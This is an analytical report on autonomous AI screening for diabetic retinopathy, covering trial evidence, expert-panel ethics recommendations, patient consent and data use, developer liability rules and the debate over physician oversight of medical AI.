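Among people with disease serious enough to refer, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, those who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other.

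Under the protocol that Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024) set out in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, both groups received the same counseling script, but only the AI group heard it in person. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of a prompt conversation, and a human grader working on the spot might do as well. The eight weeks also ran from the screening, so patients who waited two to four weeks for a result had less time to attend.

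The outcome measure is a strength because it combines the AI's accuracy with patients' attendance, which comes closer to net benefit than sensitivity does. UK-certified graders decided who had referable disease, so patients whom the AI wrongly cleared were still counted. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the people in the AI group who needed a specialist did not see one in time.

Other studies found similar effects, but their evidence is weaker. According to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the Rwandan trial of immediate results found a smaller, barely significant difference in attendance (p = 0.048). In May 2026, The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access* reported on an observational study that matched patients by their characteristics. Patients screened by AI were more likely to see a specialist, especially African-American patients,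 but matching cannot remove every difference between the groups.

Results for one system do not automatically apply to another, so each developer needs its own accuracy evidence. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that a 2026 comparison of four commercial systems on Tanzanian patients found meaningful differences in accuracy. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) provides accuracy evidence for AEYE-DS, another autonomous system, from three prospective studies in more than 1,200 patients. The studies compared the AI with several experts at a reading center. The paper's authors include staff of AEYE Health, which developed the system.

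None of these trials measured whether patients kept more of their sight. The Tanzanian investigators said in advance that theirs was too small to detect an effect on treatment or vision. Channa, Abràmoff and others published a policy model of vision loss in 2023, but its results depend on assumptions about who gets treated.

| Trial | Developer's part in it | Main measure | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
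| IDx-DR, 2018 | IDx funded it; Abràmoff was lead author | Accuracy | Non-maleficence; equity through subgroup tests |
| ACCESS | Publicly funded university trial; Abràmoff was a co-author | Exams completed | Equity |
| Bangladesh | Abràmoff was lead author, with colleagues from the charity Orbis International | Visits completed per specialist hour | Equity |
| Handheld camera | Digital Diagnostics funded it; Abràmoff was lead author | Accuracy | Non-maleficence; equity through subgroup tests |
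| Tanzania | Charities funded it; independent researchers ran it | Patients with disease who saw a specialist | Non-maleficence and equity |
| AEYE-DS | AEYE Health staff were among the authors | Accuracy | Non-maleficence |

Patient autonomy is missing from the table because no trial made it a main outcome. The closest measure is a survey in ACCESS, where 85% of the AI group said they would be likely to choose an AI exam next time and 57% said the same of an exam by an eye care provider. Patients can be satisfied with an exam without understanding how the AI works or what happens to their data.

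### What trial investigators said

Abràmoff also co-wrote two studies of what experts think such trials should look like. Both started from seven principles for clinical research that the US National Institutes of Health endorses, including social and clinical value, fair selection of participants and a favorable balance of risk and benefit.

In *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* (2024), Youssef, Nichol and colleagues interviewed 11 people involved in trials of AI for diabetic retinopathy. Six came from ACCESS and the rest from a nonprofit organization and private companies. The interviewees thought the seven principles still applied, but they were unsure how to define or measure an AI's social value.

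One investigator said that whether adding AI to clinical work improves outcomes is "a completely open question" that only a randomized trial could answer. Abràmoff's framework requires less, since an accuracy study combined with earlier evidence that treatment works is enough. Another interviewee objected to the assumption that a randomized trial must cost $40 million, because poorer countries need good evidence they can afford.

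Several concerns were about people screening may not help. One interviewee noted that patients who rarely visit a clinic are at higher risk and will also miss an AI exam offered there. More screening without better access to treatment could widen disparities. The sample probably leans toward people who think the technology is worth testing, because the interviewees had chosen to work on AI trials and two of the study's authors recruited their own ACCESS colleagues.

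### Where the expert panel departs from Abràmoff

In August 2026, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues published the second study, *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, which brought in a wider group. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The 14 panelists included ophthalmologists, bioethicists, policy experts and two patient advocates. They considered a trial much like ACCESS, rated 15 statements and then met online to agree on recommendations.

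Nine statements won strong agreement, meaning that at least 80% of raters agreed with each one. Much of what the panel supported fits Abràmoff's framework. The panel wanted investigators to describe the populations they study, show how risks fall on different groups and explain how they set sensitivity and specificity for majority and minority patients. It also wanted patients to have more say in evaluation and to know about other uses of their data.

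Abràmoff disagrees with one of the nine, in which the panel said researchers must first compare the AI with an ophthalmologist's care to judge its clinical value. He prefers to measure an AI against patients' outcomes, or a standard that predicts them, because ophthalmologists miss so many cases. Researchers could do both by having ophthalmologists examine the trial's patients, then scoring the ophthalmologists and the AI against the same prognostic standard. But an ophthalmologist's care is not the realistic alternative for patients who would otherwise get no exam.

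At the final meeting, a panelist pointed out that the AI had already been tested against a Level I standard and appeared more accurate than clinicians. The panel then agreed that trial reports should explain their reference standard and how it relates to patients' usual care. The published recommendations still call for comparison with current practice, including effects on outcomes that matter to patients. Panelists also noted that a professional can check for several diseases in one exam.

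Two statements had moderate agreement (60% to 80% of raters): that a new ethical framework is needed to better anticipate an AI's downstream effects, and that an AI's social value depends on the system around it, including access to treatment. Abràmoff's framework does consider whether patients get treated, but the evidence it requires before release is mostly about accuracy. Under the panel's recommendations, trials would assess whether patients can get follow-up care.

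Abràmoff's framework sets no limit on how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Nichol and colleagues also recommend that each trial define in advance what difference would require changes to the AI, closer monitoring or a decision not to deploy it, but they don't suggest a number either.

The panel was divided on four statements. Three were about whether evaluating AI differs from evaluating other medical interventions, and the fourth was about whether researchers should break down cost-effectiveness by population. Panelists strongly agreed that an AI may not work equally well at different sites, but they were divided on whether this makes AI different from other interventions.

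The panelists also disagreed about whether to diagnose people who cannot get treatment. Some thought it wrong to spend money finding disease in these patients. One drew a comparison with melanoma, where more diagnosis has not improved long-term outcomes. The comparison is imperfect because diabetic retinopathy has an effective treatment that is difficult to get to patients. Others answered that nobody can see disparities in treatment until patients have a diagnosis, and that refusing to screen where treatment is scarce could shut out uninsured people. By the final meeting, most panelists agreed that access to treatment should affect when and how clinics use an autonomous AI.

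A related worry was that AI could create two tiers of care, with in-person exams for wealthier patients and only software for the rest. The panel thought this less likely for the diabetic eye exam because studies had found the AI better than clinicians on average. That judgment relies partly on old studies of ophthalmologists.

The panel was small and entirely American, and only ten members completed the rating survey. With ten raters, one changed vote can move a statement from strong to moderate agreement. Panelists also read in the case description that earlier work had demonstrated the AI's safety, effectiveness and equity in children, which may have made them less critical of it. Abràmoff helped conceive the study and obtain its funding, but he is not listed among those who analyzed the responses. He disclosed that he was a director of and consultant to Digital Diagnostics.

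## Patient consent, data use and developer liability

The framework places data use and liability under patient autonomy. Most of the evidence on these topics is legal and ethical argument, because clinical trials can't determine who should control patients' data or who should pay when an AI misses a disease.

### Tracing data to a patient's permission

An autonomous eye AI uses patients' data both to train the software and to diagnose new patients. Abràmoff and colleagues want developers to act as stewards of the data in both cases. Ideally, a developer can trace each patient's data to that patient's authorization and uses the data only for the purposes the authorization covers. Security controls prevent unauthorized access, and auditable processes make it possible to check that the developer has kept to the agreed use. Openness may also include telling people whether the developer makes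 money from the data in other ways.

Suppose a patient lets a developer use photographs of her eyes to improve a test for diabetic retinopathy. If the developer then sells the photographs to a company building a test for heart disease, an audit should reveal that she never agreed to the sale. This requires the developer to keep the photographs linked to her, which would also make a leak more damaging than if they were anonymous.

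Abràmoff and colleagues give no rule for patients who withdraw their consent to data use. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has one for generative AI, which Tyroch (2026) reprints in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution proposed to the AMA. Under this policy, people should be able to opt out or ask for the deletion of their data, including training data. But deleting a photograph does not remove what the software has learned from it. A developer might have to retrain the software and then, under Abràmoff's framework, test it again.

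Payment for data is also unsettled. In *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Crew, Reidy and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine papers on AI for diabetic retinopathy, including two that Abràmoff co-wrote. They argue that a company could be taking unfair advantage of patients if it profits from their data without compensating them, but they found no example in the nine papers of how a developer had paid patients. Clinicians may also want a reward when their diagnoses are used as the correct answers for training or testing an AI. Abràmoff and colleagues note that this conflicts with patients' growing wish to control their data, but do not resolve the conflict.

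### When consent makes the data less fair

The legal scholar Barbara Evans argues in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* (2023) that relying on individual consent can make medical AI less fair. If people in some groups are less likely to agree to share their data, the training data will underrepresent those groups and the AI may serve them worse.

For example, suppose a health system has photographs from 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom belong to a minority group. If 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority consent, the developer gets photographs from 6,400 majority patients and 800 minority patients. The minority's share falls from 20% to 11%, although nobody deliberately excluded them. If both groups consent at the same rate, the shares stay the same, so the strength of the objection depends on how much the rates differ.

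Evans also doubts that consent protects privacy very well. Once an AI has learned from people who agreed to share their data, it can infer facts about similar people who refused. She points out that the consent rule is fairly recent. In the late 1970s, US medical researchers routinely used patients' records without asking. She favors an older approach that places duties on whoever holds the data, much as a doctor has duties to a patient.

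Some bioethicists would still ask for consent despite the drawback Evans describes. She quotes Franklin Miller of the National Institutes of Health, who acknowledged that asking for consent can bias a study but did not think this alone justified going without it. A patient who distrusts a company may also have good reasons to refuse, and the company's duty of care to her does not give her a way to do so.

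Evans writes about assistive software that advises clinicians, but an autonomous AI needs representative data at least as much, because no clinician is there to notice when it works badly for a group. Her objection applies to the framework's call for individual authorization, not to the audits, security controls or limits on use, which a developer could keep with or without individual authorization. Developers who ask for consent could report how many people in each group agreed, so that outsiders can see whether refusals have skewed the data.

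### Consent to a diagnosis by software

A patient must also decide whether to let software make the diagnosis. Ursin and colleagues used IDx-DR as their example in a 2021 paper on what patients need to know to give informed consent. According to Crew and colleagues, Ursin's group wanted patients to receive a description of the data that goes into the AI and the result that comes out.

Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava replied that Ursin and colleagues were right to raise the issue and that notifying patients about the AI "should be considered". They said Digital Diagnostics trains the operators and the physicians who order the exam to discuss the AI with patients. The company also developed an "AI facts label" that lists the algorithms used, their accuracy and the evidence for them.

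The label is part of the diagnostic output, so a patient who first sees it there has already taken the exam. It can help her decide whether to trust the result, but consent requires a conversation before the exam. The reply contains no evidence of how well patients understand that conversation.

The AMA's policy is firmer about timing. Clinics should tell patients about the AI at the start of any encounter in which patients interact with it directly, and patients should be able to ask a licensed clinician for a further review. That right would be valuable to patients who can easily see an eye specialist, but at a clinic without one, it would mean a referral to a separate appointment, which many people with diabetes already miss.

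### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

Abràmoff, Tobey and Char proposed in 2020 that developers should take on liability for autonomous AI. The 2021 framework paper sets out how the responsibility would be divided:

- The developer answers for harm caused by the AI's diagnosis, provided that the clinic used the system properly and on-label, meaning for the patients and purposes the regulator authorized.
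- The clinician or clinic answers for using and maintaining the system as the label and terms of service require.
- For an assistive AI, the clinician answers for the decision, possibly together with the developer.

The main argument for developer liability is fairness to the clinician. A primary care doctor who orders the AI exam usually cannot diagnose retinopathy from a photograph. Abràmoff and colleagues think it may be wrong to hold that doctor fully liable for a decision he or she would not be comfortable making alone. They also think doctors will not adopt autonomous AI if they have to bear the legal risk. Abràmoff told an AMA meeting, "We see liability as essential" (Robeznieks, *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*). He reasoned that a company claiming its AI does what a specialist does should be liable as a specialist would be.

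Because the developer's liability depends on proper, on-label use, the developer of IDx-DR would not automatically be liable for a missed case in a 15-year-old, who is below the authorized age, or for missed glaucoma. Liability for a case missed because of a blurred photograph is harder to assign, since the clinic's staff took the photograph but the developer's software should have rejected it.

Abràmoff and colleagues acknowledge that much of the responsibility may fall on a health system if it helps to build an AI for its own patients. They also note that US state medical boards did not give an autonomous AI's report the same legal status as a physician's notes unless a physician signed it. A doctor who signs the report to complete the record could appear to have endorsed a diagnosis for which the developer is responsible under the proposal.

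### What an injured patient would have to prove

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that people usually cannot label an autonomous AI's decision about one patient as simply right or wrong, especially in a chronic disease whose effects may take years to appear. Researchers can, however, compare the AI's decisions statistically with the correct ones across a large population. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore expect liability to focus on populations.

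This makes sense for judging whether an AI is good enough to use, but courts usually compensate individuals. Suppose the AI clears a man who loses part of his sight two years later. To win an ordinary negligence case against the developer, he would have to show that:

1. he had more than mild retinopathy on the day of the exam;
2. the AI missed it because the developer had been careless in designing, testing or maintaining the system;
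3. a correct result would have led to treatment that would probably have saved his sight.

The patient could fail at the first step. Unless someone examined him more thoroughly at the time, the best evidence may be the photographs the AI analyzed. In the handheld-camera trial, trained graders who saw only the AI's photographs missed the same sight-threatening disease it did, so an expert witness could honestly testify that such a photograph showed nothing wrong. The patient might then have to argue that the developer chose an inadequate camera, although the FDA had authorized it.

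The second step is difficult because even an AI that works as intended misses some cases. An AI with 87% sensitivity misses 130 of every 1,000 patients with the disease. If negligence requires carelessness, the AI's error alone does not give any of these 130 patients a claim.

Statistics may not help patients much even when the developer has been careless. Suppose a badly tested update lowers sensitivity to 80%, so that the AI misses 200 patients instead of 130. The update caused 70 of the 200 misses, and with no other information, each missed patient has only a 35% chance of being one of the 70. A civil court normally asks whether the developer's fault more likely than not caused the harm, so a developer could injure dozens of people without any of them being able to prove it. The chance passes 50% only if the update more than doubles the number of misses, which means a sensitivity below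 74%.

Stored data could solve this problem. If the developer keeps the man's photographs and the old version of the software, an expert can run that version on them and see whether it would have flagged him. The escrow arrangement that the framework recommends for trial data could also be used here, because an independent party would hold the evidence.

For the third step, the patient has to show that he would have gone to a specialist. Trials of AI screening suggest that many people with a positive result do not go, which gives the developer another defense.

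Abràmoff and colleagues also see a danger for developers. A full comparison with patients' outcomes is too expensive for a single lawsuit, so a court may judge the AI against the opinion of one physician or a small group. Abràmoff distrusts this kind of reference standard most, and it could make a correct AI look wrong.

### How the proposal has fared

Abràmoff and colleagues say the AMA endorsed their view in its 2019 policy. In it, the AMA states that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and "must accept this liability" by carrying insurance and through their agreements with users. The AMA adopted the policy a year before Abràmoff, Tobey and Char published their paper, and Robeznieks describes the company as aligned with the AMA's policy, so it is unclear how far either side influenced the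 other. The policy also benefits the AMA's own members, who would otherwise face some of the claims.

The AMA repeated the clause in its broader 2024 policy and reaffirmed it in 2025. The 2024 policy adds that physicians should not be liable for an AI's performance when they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. Under the same policy, if a hospital or insurer makes doctors use an AI in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk, liability should pass to that hospital or insurer. Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava wrote that the AMA now "required" developers to assume liability, but the AMA is a professional association and its policy does not bind developers or courts. The AMA itself expects courts to settle most liability questions (*Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, 2024).

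In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also targets indemnification clauses in AI vendors' contracts, in which one party agrees to cover another's losses. A developer could publicly accept liability but use such a clause to make a clinic cover the cost.

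*Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, describes how developers can limit their financial risk. They may buy insurance, negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or have the hospital cover losses that were its own staff's fault. The last arrangement fits Abràmoff's proposal, but a cap may not. If a patient wins $3 million from a hospital because of the AI's error, and the contract limits the developer's share to $1 million, the hospital has to pay the other $2 million even if it used the AI properly. The patient did not sign the contract, so a cap would not normally stop her from suing the developer directly.

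Saenz and colleagues also describe a narrower kind of liability than the 2020 proposal seems to provide. A patient could sue a developer for negligence, for instance if it mixed its test and training data, and a hospital could sue for breach of contract if the AI did not perform as specified. Neither claim covers a patient whose disease a carefully tested AI misses. Abràmoff's proposal refers to harm from the AI's diagnosis but does not specify whether the patient must also prove fault. Without a fault requirement, the developer would pay for many more injuries.

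The paper considers eight scenarios for physician liability from earlier legal work, which vary by whether the AI is right, whether it recommends standard care and whether the physician follows it. Physicians face a serious risk of liability in only two of them, when they ignore a correct recommendation of standard care or follow a wrong recommendation of nonstandard care, and simulated jurors often excused the second. Saenz and colleagues therefore expect judges and juries to favor physicians who follow a rigorously validated AI.

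Simulated jurors' decisions are limited evidence, since many real cases settle or end before reaching a jury. If following the AI is legally safest, a doctor may also be reluctant to act on a suspicion that it is wrong, for example when a patient with a negative result complains of blurred vision. Saenz and colleagues accept that only real lawsuits will bring clarity.

Abràmoff is executive secretary of the AI Healthcare Coalition, which also uses the name Coalition for Healthcare AI. The coalition calls for "liability or other protections" in proportion to an AI's autonomy and intended use, with no undue burden beyond that of "comparable entities". It does not define "comparable entities", which could mean ophthalmologists, who are liable for negligence, or device manufacturers, which may be liable for defective products. Its members can therefore support the principle without agreeing on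 what liability they would bear.

Digital Diagnostics says that it assumes liability for IDx-DR, but no known published contract, insurance policy or court ruling shows that the company, or any other developer of autonomous diagnostic AI, has paid for a missed diagnosis. The lack of cases may mean that few patients have been harmed, that claims have been settled privately, or that patients cannot prove their claims. The company could easily support its statement by publishing the liability terms of its standard contract.

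### Other liability rules

A 2023 systematic review, *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, found several theories of liability but no agreement among them. The main theories differ in who pays and what the patient must prove.

| Rule | Who pays | What the patient must show | Difficulty for an autonomous eye exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Developer | The developer's carelessness caused the harm | Patients missed by a well-tested AI get nothing |
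| Product liability | Developer | A defect in the AI caused the harm | A miss within the expected error rate may not count as a defect |
| Reversed burden of proof | Developer, unless it can rebut the claim | Facts that suggest an AI error | The developer may pay for harm it did not cause |
| Institutional liability | Clinic or hospital | The AI's error caused the harm | Poorer clinics may decide not to offer the exam |
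| No-fault compensation | A fund | Harm that the fund covers | Developers have less reason to improve unless their contributions depend on their errors |

Reversing the burden of proof would help with the problems the injured man faced. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) suggests this approach because patients may be unable to explain how an algorithm caused their injury. The European Union proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 that would have made such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it, as Iong (2026) notes in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

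Iong would keep clinicians responsible for assistive AI but place more liability on organizations as an AI becomes more autonomous, backed by insurance and monitoring after release. Hospitals can usually afford to pay, and holding them liable would give them a reason to check the AI before using it. Iong rejects making the AI itself a legal person, because its developers and users could then escape responsibility.

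*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) finds that the best liability rule depends on what the records contain. Suppose a patient goes blind after an AI exam. If the records include the photographs, the result, the referral and whether she attended, a court may be able to tell whether the cause was the AI's error, a missed appointment or the natural course of the disease. Chan finds that making the developer pay for the AI's errors works well in that case. If the records include only the exam and her later blindness, the same rule would also make the developer pay for harm to patients who ignored a referral.

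Chan also points out that developers can design the records on which their future liability depends. They could leave out details that would help patients, or program the AI to issue so many warnings that someone else always seems to be at fault. Abràmoff's proposal is weak here because it assigns liability without specifying what evidence the developer must keep for an injured patient. His existing demands for auditable data and independent escrow would be a good basis for such a requirement.

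### The dispute over keeping doctors in the loop

In August 2026 the debate turned to whether doctors should supervise AI at all. Ezekiel Emanuel (a former White House health policy adviser), Khosla and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors, or than doctors working with AI. They considered five tasks: taking a patient's history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

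They argue against supervision because a doctor may overrule an AI that is right. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Collaboration improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. In one study of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians using it scored 76%.

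Most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated tasks. The AI models in these studies are also out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform in a clinic. Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together. This exception is relevant because retinal diagnosis also depends on reading images, although IDx-DR has its own trial evidence. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. One is chief executive of an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

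The AMA takes the opposite view. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that physicians "have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The American College of Physicians also says AI should complement doctors' decisions, not replace them, Medical Economics reported. Both groups have interests at stake too, since autonomous AI could reduce the work and income of the doctors they represent.

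Abràmoff and Danton Char had taken up the question two years earlier in an American Journal of Bioethics commentary, *What Do We Do with Physicians When Autonomous AI-Enabled Workflow is Better* (2024). Abràmoff's liability proposal already assumes that some AI will work without a doctor's review. Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues also call for new approaches to liability. Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) lists liability among the obstacles to using autonomous AI widely.

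The AMA's support for Abràmoff's proposal is in tension with its insistence on human oversight. Under its 2024 policy, with few exceptions, a qualified human should be able to override an AI's medical decisions, and that person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Most primary care doctors could not perform the diabetic eye exam themselves, so applying the rule strictly would again require a specialist, whose absence the AI is meant to address.

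Whyte told Axios that he does not consider performing a diagnostic test to be the practice of medicine. On that view, IDx-DR could work alone as a test while a physician remains in charge of the patient's care. Abràmoff, by contrast, bases his argument for developer liability on the view that the AI makes a medical decision that specialists used to make.
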